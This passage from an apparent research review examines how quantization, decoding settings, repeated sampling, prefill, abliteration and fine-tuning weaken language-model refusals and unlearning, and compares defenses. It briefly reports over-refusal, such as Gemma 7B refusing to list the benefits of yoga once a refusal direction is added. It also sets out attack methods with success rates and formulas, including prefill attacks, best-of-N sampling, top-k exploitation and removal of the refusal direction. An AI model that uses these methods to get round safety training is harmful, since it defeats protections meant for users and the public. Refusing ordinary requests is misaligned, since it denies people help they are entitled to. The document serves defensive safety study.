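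This calculation treats the results as independent. If every version received the same 300 requests, comparing the answers request by request would be a more sensitive test. INT4 complied with 57 unsafe requests and the original with 44, and that difference of 13 would be significant if no more than 43 answers had changed, counting both directions. But the table contains twelve comparisons with the original, and the largest of twelve differences is more likely to be a fluke than a single one chosen in advance. After the standard (Bonferroni) correction, even the rise in deception narrowly misses significance. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once, without confidence intervals, and warn that close results may be noise.

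They attribute the uneven damage partly to how subtle the requests are. The two tests that changed most at INT4 were the deception test, which includes morally gray requests, and the test of ordinary users' requests, which are often vague. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four tests. On multiple-choice tests, they found no clear difference between how well safety and general ability held up.

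On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.67 percent at 16 bits to 77.56 percent at INT4, but the share of incoherent answers also rose, from 3.11 to 42 percent. An answer counted as incoherent if more than 30 percent of its three-word sequences were repeats. At least 53.56 percent of the 16-bit answers were both coherent and compliant, and at most 58 percent of the INT4 answers were, because only 58 percent were coherent. Coherent compliance therefore rose by no more than about 4.4 points, compared with about 21 points for overall compliance. A repetitive answer can still contain something harmful, but much of the apparent harm here came from a judge counting incoherent text as compliant.

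Agnihotri and colleagues also showed that an input can be found which affects the compressed model more than the original.

Another test of Qwen3-4B found no increase in harmful answers. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) gave six models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The share of harmful answers from Qwen3-4B was 4.8 percent at 16 bits, 3.8 percent at 8 bits and 4.8 percent at 4 bits. The share did not rise at 4 bits for any of the six models. Agnihotri and colleagues used a different 4-bit format and put five worked examples before each request. Either difference could explain why the results disagree, as could the choice of requests or judge.

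Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that the stable rate hides a loss of safety margin. They used the activations just before the answer began to estimate which words the model was ready to use. The chance that a harmful request evoked more words associated with compliance than a harmless one was 0.50 at 16 bits and about 0.55 at 4 bits. This could be an early warning, but the measure is hard to interpret because polite refusals use some of the same words. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.66 at full precision, yet it refused 96 percent of the harmful requests.

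### Rounding, or the training that comes with it

*Q-resafe* reports much larger losses of safety. It tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests before quantization, at four precisions.

| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | *Q-resafe* repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4-bit | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
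| 3-bit | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2-bit | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

Every method does worse with fewer bits. But AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA all train the model further during quantization, here on harmless conversations, and most of their damage is already present at 8 bits, where rounding errors are tiny. Going from 8 to 4 bits adds less than two points for each. The training is the more likely cause, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. When the 4-bit QLoRA model was trained on ten directly harmful examples instead, in effect a fine-tuning attack, the rate reached 85.3 percent.

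AWQ involves no such training, so its rise to 10.5 percent at 8 bits is harder to explain, especially since Prosvirnin and colleagues saw almost no change at that precision. *Q-resafe* also reports 42.4 percent for AWQ at 4 bits, but in a test with altered decoding settings. The uncompressed model already complied 25.1 percent of the time under those settings, so quantization added about 17 points.

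The repair in the last column is a further round of direct preference optimization. It trains the quantized model to prefer the full-precision model's answer to its own on each prompt, updating only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. Ordinary preference optimization worked about as well on the 4-bit LLM-QAT model (1.5 percent, against 1.6 with the repair) but took eight times as much computing. After either kind of training, a 4-bit model can refuse nearly as reliably as the original, so low precision doesn't in itself rule out good safeguards.

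Earlier studies disagree about whether quantization makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak. *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (2024) found that fine-tuning generally made jailbreaks more successful, whereas the effect of quantization varied. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, summarize that study as showing that moderate quantization may make a model harder to jailbreak, while excessive quantization may make it easier. They also cite Belkhiter and colleagues (2024), who found that quantized models were more resistant to transferred attacks, which use prompts developed against a different model, but less resistant to direct attacks, which target the quantized model itself. One possible reason is that an optimized prompt exploits details of particular weights. Rounding changes those details,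 so the old prompt fails, but an attacker who starts again can find a new one. An evaluator who reuses prompts found on the full-precision model could then mistake their failure for an improvement in robustness.

Al Hakim and colleagues found that quantization weakened safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Keeping the weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits reduced the damage.

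### Forgotten knowledge comes back

Quantization affects unlearning far more consistently. Zhang and colleagues used several methods to make models forget BBC news articles or Harry Potter novels they had been trained on. With methods designed to also preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. 8-bit quantization restored very little of it.

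Zhang and colleagues propose that rounding can erase the changes made by unlearning. These changes are usually very small, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose unlearning moves the weight of 0.23 in the earlier example to 0.21. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.2, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 0.231 and 0.213, so most of the change remains. If the change disappears in enough weights, quantizing the unlearned model gives nearly the same result as quantizing the original.

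The detailed scores for one unlearning method applied to the Harry Potter model fit this account well. Higher scores mean closer agreement with the correct text or answer.

| Model | Reciting the novels | Questions on the novels | Questions on material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, full precision | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Original, 4-bit | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |

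The second row is much closer to the third than to the first, even for the material that the model was supposed to keep. Quantization restored the material that unlearning had removed on purpose, along with other material it had damaged by accident. A comparison model trained without the novels had nothing to recover, so it scored about 14 on recitation with or without quantization.

Still, this account doesn't explain everything, because a change smaller than one step sometimes crosses a rounding boundary. With steps of 0.1, moving a weight from 0.26 to 0.24 changes its 4-bit value from 0.3 to 0.2, five times the original change. If every weight changed by 0.02, this would happen to about one in five. The account doesn't explain why these enlarged changes fail to preserve the forgetting.

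Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, suggest that the unlearned state is fragile in general. If rounding changes a weight by e, the loss changes by roughly

slope × e + ½ × curvature × e²

They plotted the loss around an unlearned model and found that the loss for forgetting curved much more sharply than the loss for retained knowledge. A small change to the weights in any direction could therefore undo the forgetting while leaving other knowledge intact. On the news data, they report that the model's knowledge of what it was meant to forget rose from about 13 percent of the original model's to 54 percent after quantization to 4 bits.

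Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error would help distinguish the two explanations. The noise should restore less knowledge than rounding does if rounding erases the unlearning step itself, and about as much if the unlearned state is merely fragile.

The proposed remedies differ accordingly. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to fewer parts of the model, so that rounding would erase fewer of the changes. For the unlearned Harry Potter model in the table, this lowered the recitation score at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on material to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. *QUAIL* (2026), which found recovery of more than 80 percent in some settings, trains the unlearned model's outputs to differ from the original's by a minimum margin. During unlearning, Wang and colleagues simulate rounding errors in the about 0.1 percent of weights to which forgetting is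 especially sensitive, and they update only some of the layers. In one test on the news data, this lowered the quantized model's score on questions about the forgotten articles from 50.9 to 33.0 and its score on retained material from 45.8 to 38.9.

Rounding might also erase changes that made a model less safe. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested an abliterated Qwen3-4B, and its share of harmful answers fell from 90.4 to 87.5 percent at 4 bits. The difference is only nine answers out of 313, which chance could easily explain. But harmful and harmless requests were also easier to tell apart from the model's activations after rounding (0.68, up from 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). This is at least consistent with quantization having partly undone the edit.

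Refusal survives quantization much better than unlearning does. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B still declined at least 80% of unsafe requests, whereas the unlearned models regained most of the knowledge they had been trained to forget. Refusal training may change the weights more than unlearning does, or spread its effect over more of them. Whatever the reason, how well one of these safeguards survives quantization is a poor guide to how well the other will.

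### Rounding compared with random noise

*Aligned but Fragile* offers the most direct evidence on whether a model that resists quantization also resists other small changes to its weights. It compared quantizing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 4 bits with adding random noise to its weights or activations, and scored harmful compliance in three ways. Averaged over the three, the attack success rate was 10.8 percent for the unmodified model and 20.7 percent for the 4-bit model. The mildest weight noise raised the rate only to 14.0 percent, even though it increased perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, more than quantization did. The strongest weight noise raised the rate to 22.4 percent but more than doubled perplexity, which quantization raised by only 9 percent. Quantization therefore harmed safety more than noise did, relative to the effect of each on general ability.

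The researchers then gave the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short refinement meant to make it robust to disturbances in general. The refinement uses zeroth-order optimization. At each step it nudges the weights by a small random amount v, first one way and then the other, and compares the losses:

estimated gradient = (loss(θ + βv) − loss(θ − βv)) ÷ 2β × v

Here θ stands for the weights and β for the size of the nudge. Because the method evaluates the model only when it is disturbed, it should favor weights for which nearby weights are also safe. The next table shows how many percentage points each disturbance added to the attack success rate, again averaged over the three measures.

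| Disturbance | Original model | After safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 9.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Strong weight noise | 11.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Activation noise | 20.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement in the first two rows. In this model, it cut the added harm from quantization and from weight noise by about six points each, but the added harm from activation noise by less than three. The extra training probably helped by widening the margin of many refusals, though if that were its only effect, we would expect a larger gain against activation noise.

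The refinement added little. Each rate appears to come from about 300 requests, and if so, most of its gains are within sampling error. A version that refined all layers instead of only the most sensitive ones helped most clearly with 4-bit weights, lowering the HarmBench rate from 9.0 to 6.7 percent. The rates didn't change at all under strong weight noise, which is odd because the method works by adding random noise to the weights.

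Other ways of compressing a model may have different effects. Che and colleagues found that pruning grouped with simple prompt attacks. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) found that replacing large weight matrices with products of smaller ones generally made models more robust to altered inputs in classification tasks. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) found that weaknesses deliberately planted for one kind of compression did not appear under another, with one exception. Passing a safety test after quantization is therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted source will stay safe after pruning.

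## What decoding settings and repeated sampling do to safeguards

Different decoding settings can weaken safeguards without changing the model's weights, because a model that nearly always refuses a request usually still assigns a small probability to complying.

### A small remainder of compliance

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and only three tokens can begin its answer. "I" (as in "I can't help with that") has a probability of 96 percent, "Sorry" has 3.5 percent and "Sure" has 0.5 percent. Dividing the tokens' scores by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, this means taking square roots, which gives 0.980, 0.187 and 0.071. These add up to 1.238, so the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.5 percent to 0.071 ÷ 1.238, or 5.7 percent.

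| Settings | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 96% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Temperature 2 | 79.2% | 15.1% | 5.7% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 2, top-p with p = 0.95 | 79.2% | 15.1% | 5.7% |

At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so this model never opens with "Sure".

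The last two rows show how the settings interact. At temperature 1, "I" alone exceeds the 95 percent that top-p requires, so top-p discards the other two tokens. At temperature 2, "I" and "Sorry" add up to only 94.3 percent, so top-p keeps "Sure" too. This assumes that the software applies the temperature first, as it usually does. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens however improbable they are, so with k = 3 it would keep "Sure" even at a probability of one in a million.

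Repeated attempts expose the same remainder without any change of settings. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that refuses a harmful request 99.9 percent of the time (p = 0.001) has about a 1 percent chance of complying at least once in 10 attempts, 9.5 percent in 100 and 63 percent in 1,000. A higher temperature reduces the number of attempts needed. If every answer that opens with "Sure" is harmful, an attacker has an even chance of success after 139 attempts at temperature 1 and after 12 at temperature 2.

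### When attempts share their luck

The formula can mislead when p varies between requests. Suppose p is 0.01 for one request and zero for nine others, so that it averages 0.001. After 1,000 attempts at each, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded with only one of the ten requests, or 10 percent, whereas the formula gives 63 percent if the average p is used.

A similar problem arises in best-of-N attacks, which alter a prompt at random many times and keep any version that works. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models an attacker who makes N altered versions of a request and samples M answers to each. All the answers to one version share that version's luck, so the chance of success is

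1 − (average over versions of (1 − p)^M)^N

If one version in ten has p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0, an attacker who tries 100 versions once each succeeds 63 percent of the time. An attacker who samples 100 answers to a single version succeeds only 10 percent of the time, because nine versions in ten never work.

Biroli also proposes a formula for p itself, borrowed from the physics of particles crossing an energy barrier:

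p = e^(−α − η/T), capped at 1

Here α is the part of the barrier that depends on the request but not on temperature. The other part, η, varies between altered versions of the request and matters less as the temperature T rises. If two requests each succeed once in 1,000 attempts at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 increases the success rate to 1.2 percent for a request with an α of 2, but only to 0.16 percent for one with an α of 6. Temperature could therefore matter a lot for one model and hardly at all for another that is equally safe at the default setting. In the fitted values, the barrier was mostly η for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and mostly α for Gemma-2-9B.

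The formula did well in tests on small open models, though most tests added random noise to the numerical form of the prompt instead of changing its text. Biroli used at most 100 versions of each request to predict the share of requests that two Qwen models would still withstand after up to 10,000 versions. The predictions were typically within a factor of about 1.2, while an earlier statistical method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Other researchers had described the decline as a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the remaining share by the same factor. Biroli found that the decline steepened as attempts increased, so extrapolating a power law from a few attempts can make a model look safer than it is.

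The number of attempts can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose model A complies with each harmful request 1 percent of the time, while model B complies with half of them 10 percent of the time and with the other half 0.01 percent of the time. On a single attempt, A is safer, with an average success rate of 1 percent against about 5 percent for B. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded with practically every request to A but only about 55 percent of those to B. Biroli reaches the same conclusion in general form, showing that a wide spread in difficulty between requests makes a model less safe when the attacker makes few attempts and safer when the attacker makes many.

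Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a safe model will seem to have failed on 63 percent of requests after 1,000 attempts per request. This is a serious concern for the Qwen results because, in a blind check of answers from one of the two models, people agreed with only 14 percent of the main judge's harmful verdicts, compared with 79 percent of a stricter judge's. The formula fitted about as well with either judge, but the absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge.

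### What changed settings do to real models

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that changing the decoding settings alone weakened the safeguards of open chat models of the time. They suspected that safety training had tuned the models to the default settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to keep refusals stable at high temperatures, describes the increase in harmful answers from changing the settings as substantial.

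In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) examined this more closely with a program that searches the many answers a model could give. It first samples some answers normally, then explores unlikely openings and follows those that seem most likely to lead to a harmful answer. They call this kind of program a jailbreak oracle.

Lin and colleagues gave eight models 128 harmful requests without any jailbreak. At its default settings, which use top-p, Llama 3.1 8B produced a harmful answer to 11.7 percent of the requests under plain repeated sampling and to 24.2 percent under the guided search. When they switched the model to top-k, the search succeeded on more than 90 percent of the requests for every value of k they tried. Their explanation, much like the three-token example, is that when a model is confident in its refusal, top-p discards nearly all other tokens,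 including ones top-k would keep.

A user who switched to top-k would not get harmful answers 90 percent of the time, because the search looks for improbable answers. Lin and colleagues accept an answer if it is at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical answer of the same length, and compare this to a jailbreak that appears once in 10,000 generations. But any particular long answer, even a typical one, is extremely unlikely, so a user might never see the one the search found. Many similar harmful answers could still be fairly likely together. The rate of harmful answers under plain sampling better indicates what users would encounter.

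The judge is a concern here too, because the search had a small language model score about 9,700 candidate answers per request, which gave it many chances to make a mistake. Even so, the gap between top-k and top-p is large, and the same judge scored both. Lin and colleagues also found 30 requests on which the search failed at the default settings but succeeded under every alternative. They take this as support for the suspicion that safety training overfits to the defaults. That may be right, but a model without this flaw could show the same pattern if its default settings cut off more unlikely tokens than the alternatives do.

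Changing the decoding method can also make prompt attacks more successful. Lin and colleagues tested prompts that one attack had produced against Qwen 3. Under greedy decoding, 13 percent of the prompts worked, but the search found harmful answers to 47 percent. For a different attack on Llama 3.1, the share rose from 25 to 39 percent.

Park and colleagues tested three prompt attacks on Llama-2-7B at different temperatures. With no personality description in the system prompt, the first attack succeeded on 2 percent of 50 requests at temperature 0 and 20 percent at temperature 1. Adding a personality description had raised this attack's success rate to 58 percent at temperature 0, but the differences between system prompts shrank as the temperature rose. The second attack's success rate was between 16 and 18 percent under every system prompt at temperature 0, and the rates differed more at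 higher temperatures. The third attack showed no clear trend.

Some of this is simple arithmetic. The next table assumes that the model makes a single choice between refusing and complying.

| Chance of complying at temperature 1 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 2 | 100 attempts at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

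Greedy decoding turns every chance of complying below 50 percent into 0 and every chance above 50 percent into 100. If a system prompt raises the chance from 40 to 60 percent, the model goes from never complying to always complying at temperature 0, but its compliance rate rises by only 20 points at temperature 1. This could explain why the differences shrank for the first attack. It doesn't explain the results for the second attack. Park and colleagues suggest that this attack influences the greedy answer so strongly that the system prompt has little effect until sampling becomes more random.

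The last row of the table shows that a higher temperature can even make a strong attack less successful. More generally, raising the temperature can't help much when an attack already works. This may be why Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, saw "only marginal effects" when they varied the temperature from 0 to 1.6 in attacks on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Those attacks mostly succeeded anyway. However, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attacks on two reasoning models with an added safety defense generally became more successful with a higher temperature, a higher top-p and a larger k, and that temperature had the largest effect.

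### Prefill, between prompt and decoding

A prefill replaces the start of the model's answer and leaves the request unchanged. In the three-token example, a user who prefills "Sure" raises its probability from 0.5 to 100 percent. Prefill therefore resembles an extreme decoding setting, but it also resembles a prompt, because the model reads the prefilled text before continuing. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) puts prefill in the same class as changed sampling settings, separate from attacks on the user's input. This grouping makes practical sense because a vendor can block both by not giving users those controls.

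The largest test of prefill so far covers 50 open-weight models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, wrote prefills in 23 styles, with five variants of each, for 179 plainly harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if two judges agreed. An attacker who could use all 115 prefills succeeded on nearly every request for almost all the models. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, where the attacker succeeded on 75 percent of requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

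Struppek and colleagues also gave the models each request 115 times without a prefill, which separates the effect of prefilling from that of repetition. Repetition alone produced at least one harmful answer from a DeepSeek-R1 model on 83 percent of requests. That model may have complied on as few as 1.5 percent of attempts on average, according to the repeated-sampling formula. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused much more consistently, so most of their increase came from the prefills.

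The number of variants matters for prefill too. Kuo and colleagues used a single fixed prefill, which had only a small effect on an undefended Llama model.

A prefill's content affects how often it succeeds, as a prompt's does. Over six recent models, a generic promise to help succeeded on an average of 20 percent of requests, a promise that named the topic on 47 percent, and the best style on 74 percent. This spread suggests that prefill does more than skip the moment when a model would normally refuse, because otherwise almost any agreeable opening should work. Position also matters. On GPT-OSS-120B, prefills succeeded on 25 percent of requests at one point in the response and on at least 99 percent at another.

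Struppek and colleagues compared three of the models with their abliterated versions. With five attempts per request and no prefill, the abliterated Qwen3-Next Thinking complied with 78 percent of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct with 92 percent and GPT-OSS-120B with 98 percent. These rates are close to those for prefill with all 115 variants, and Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant model under both attacks. A judge preferred the prefilled answers from GPT-OSS-120B 87 percent of the time, but the abliterated answers from the two Qwen models 86 and 92 percent of the time. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but the results show that two attacks can succeed about equally often and still differ in how useful the answers are.

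### A surface of its own or a multiplier

Temperature, top-k, top-p and repeated sampling mostly amplify other attacks. They need the model to have some probability of complying, which a reworded request, a fine-tuning run or coarser rounding of the weights can raise. Prefill is closer to a prompt attack because its success depends so much on its content. Decoding becomes a separate attack surface when someone replaces the model's probabilities instead of just sampling from them differently. Peláez-González and colleagues describe one such attack, which mixes in the probabilities of a second, unsafe model.

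The effects of quantization and decoding changes don't always multiply, so "multiplier" is a loose term. In the *Q-resafe* tests, quantizing a model to 4 bits raised its rate of harmful compliance by about 17 percentage points at both the default decoding settings and altered ones. This looks more like each change breaking the safeguards on a separate set of requests than like one change magnifying the other's effect.

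If decoding is mainly a multiplier, models should rank much the same before and after a change of settings. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested models in ten languages and found that changing the sampling settings barely altered their estimated safety, though it used translated requests and no elaborate jailbreaks. If rankings do hold steady, adding decoding results to a principal component analysis would largely duplicate the prompt results and inflate the first component. Rankings could still change if some developers fit their safety training more closely to default settings than others do, or if requests vary more widely in difficulty for some models than for others, as with models A and B.

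Repeated sampling should also affect the measured correlations between other surfaces. With a single greedy answer, a model that complies once in 100 attempts and one that complies once in 100,000 both score zero. A few hundred samples would separate them, and if the safer one also resists fine-tuning or steering better, a correlation would appear. With far more samples, both models would eventually fail on every request and the correlation would disappear again.

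One result from Lin and colleagues suggests that a defense designed for another kind of attack can also leave few harmful answers for decoding changes to expose. They tested a model with latent adversarial training, which prepares it for disturbances to its activations. Their search found no harmful answers at the default settings and succeeded on 2.3 percent of requests (three of 128) with top-k. The defense may have made compliance improbable across the range of possible answers, or it may have made the model refuse too much, as it did in one of the models that Brugere and colleagues trained. Testing the same model on harmless requests would help tell these explanations apart.

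## Why some attacks succeed together and others do not

Researchers have proposed three weaknesses that attacks on different surfaces might exploit. Refusal may depend on a single direction in the model's activations. Safety training may change little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Training a model to refuse may also leave its dangerous knowledge in place, so any attack that gets past the refusal can reach it. All three could be true at once. Experiments that repair one weakness and then try several attacks give the best evidence of which attacks depend on it.

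### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

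The same study links this direction to prompt attacks. Arditi and colleagues gave 128 harmful requests to a small model, Qwen 1.8B, in three versions: unchanged, followed by a suffix that jailbreaks the model, and followed by random text of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the unchanged requests and for those with random text. With the jailbreak suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The components that contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A prompt and an edit to the activations can therefore both suppress the refusal direction, though this evidence comes from one model and one suffix.

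Their comparison of five models may also support the ranking claim, but only weakly. Success rates for abliteration and the prompt attack GCG correlate at 0.98 across these models. This may mostly reflect how two model families respond to a system prompt. The three Llama 2 models resisted both attacks fairly well, and the two Qwen models resisted neither. Llama 2's resistance to abliteration also depended heavily on its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Without that prompt, abliteration's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 22.6 to 79.9 percent, slightly above the 74.8 percent for Qwen 7B.

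In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several more directions that control refusal and barely interact with the original one, although each new one worked less well. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

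Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions that lack necessary information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. If two directions have cosine similarity c, removing one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length, or 87 percent when c is 0.5. Consistent with this, when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that they should refuse for other reasons.

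However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. So successful steering along one direction doesn't show that refusal has only one component. Such steering is still a useful tool. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in the same way and confirmed that steering along them had the expected effects.

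Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, tried to prevent attackers from using the direction. They reasoned that a concept is harder to capture with one direction when the activations have fewer dimensions. One of their defenses applies a random projection to part of every layer. The other, a bottleneck, halves the activations' dimensions at one point in the model and then expands them again. They trained the modified models further and steered them against refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

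| Model | Original, no attack | Original, steered | Projection, steered | Bottleneck, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 3% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 92% | 41% | 90% | 82% |
| Qwen2-7B | 99% | 11% | 89% | 23% |

Some of the protection came from the extra training. Without a projection or bottleneck, that training brought Llama 2 to 55 or 66 percent under attack, depending on the training method. It didn't help Gemma and hardly changed Qwen2, so most of the protection in those models came from the compression. With the projection, the Llama model could no longer answer many prompts about databases, dialogue summaries or arithmetic. The bottleneck preserved more ability but gave Qwen2 little protection.

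These results support the idea that the refusal direction is a cause of vulnerability to steering, but they don't show that it explains other attacks. It doesn't seem to explain fine-tuning attacks, because INSEP hid the refusal direction well enough to block abliteration but still failed after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a cause that would cover more surfaces. They start from a simple identity:

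probability of a harmful answer = probability of its opening × probability of the rest, given that opening

Suppose the opening of a harmful response has a probability of 0.001, and the rest has a probability of 0.9 given that opening. The model is safe in ordinary use because the product is only 0.0009. But safety training has changed only the first factor, and several attacks can overcome that change. A prefill sets the first factor to 1. GCG searches for text that makes an agreeable opening likely. Repeated sampling eventually produces such an opening even when it is unlikely, and fine-tuning can permanently make it likely.

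Safety-trained models seem to rely on the first few words of their answers to refuse harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but only 2.1 percent of the time when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

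They also compared the two versions' predictions at each token of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over possible tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a token's probability in the safety-trained model and q is its probability in the base model. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

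To test whether this shallowness causes the vulnerabilities, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. These are the model's attack success rates before and after that training.

| Attack | Original | Deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
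| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning that plants a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% |

One change to the model weakened attacks through prompts, decoding and weights, which is some of the best evidence for a shared cause. But attack success fell by more than 90 percent for prefill, by about half for GCG and by only 12 percent for the hidden trigger. If shallow training were the whole explanation, GCG and the hidden trigger should have weakened more. Half of the added safety examples were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, so some of the improvement may come from more refusal training.

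Fine-tuning starts by changing the model's predictions for the first tokens of an answer. Six training steps on harmful examples raised attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and predictions changed most at the start of the answer. Training on harmless dialogue summaries also had most of its effect early, raising attack success to 22.1 percent after ten steps and only 25.5 percent after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model assigns high probability to a stock phrase at the start of helpful answers. The summaries lack this phrase, so the first steps change the predictions for opening tokens too much. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, final attack success was 3.8 percent instead of 23.4. An evaluator who fine-tunes models on harmless data could therefore get very different results depending on how the training begins.

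Qi and colleagues then protected the first tokens during fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the training signal for each token by

weight = 2 ÷ (1 + (new probability ÷ original probability)^β)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. A larger β makes it shrink faster. If a token has become ten times as likely, β = 2, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, gives a weight of 2 ÷ 101, or about 0.02, so training on that token nearly stops. The weight is 0.89 with β = 0.1, the value used from the sixth token on.

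Protecting the first five tokens, combined with a gradual start, cut the success of harmful fine-tuning from 88.9 to 4.6 percent, and the model learned to summarize dialogues almost as well as with ordinary training. With β = 0.1 for every token, the rate was 86.2 percent, so the reduction came from the protection of the first five tokens. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could use this method, but it offers no protection against someone who has the weights, because they can train the model however they like.

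More recent work supports the connection with prefill. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, and the resulting models withstood prefill better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models can still detect harm late in an answer. Partway through a harmful answer, the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn. The activations at those markers revealed the harm, more clearly the longer the answer had become. A shallowly trained model's main problem may therefore be failing to act on the harm it detects, rather than failing to detect it.

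The refusal direction and the first tokens may partly describe the same mechanism, because the activations at the end of the prompt determine how the answer begins. Labunets' finding that varied refusal openings make abliteration less effective suggests this. Abliterating the model that Qi and colleagues trained would test it more directly.

### Attacks that reinforce each other

*Steering Externalities* tested how innocent uses of steering affect jailbreaks in three older chat models. It derived two steering vectors from harmless instructions, one meant to reduce unnecessary refusals and the other to make models answer in JSON, a data format. The first raised Llama-3-8B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 2 to 38.5 percent. The JSON vector, though unrelated to safety, raised Llama-2-7B's compliance from 0 to 11.5 percent.

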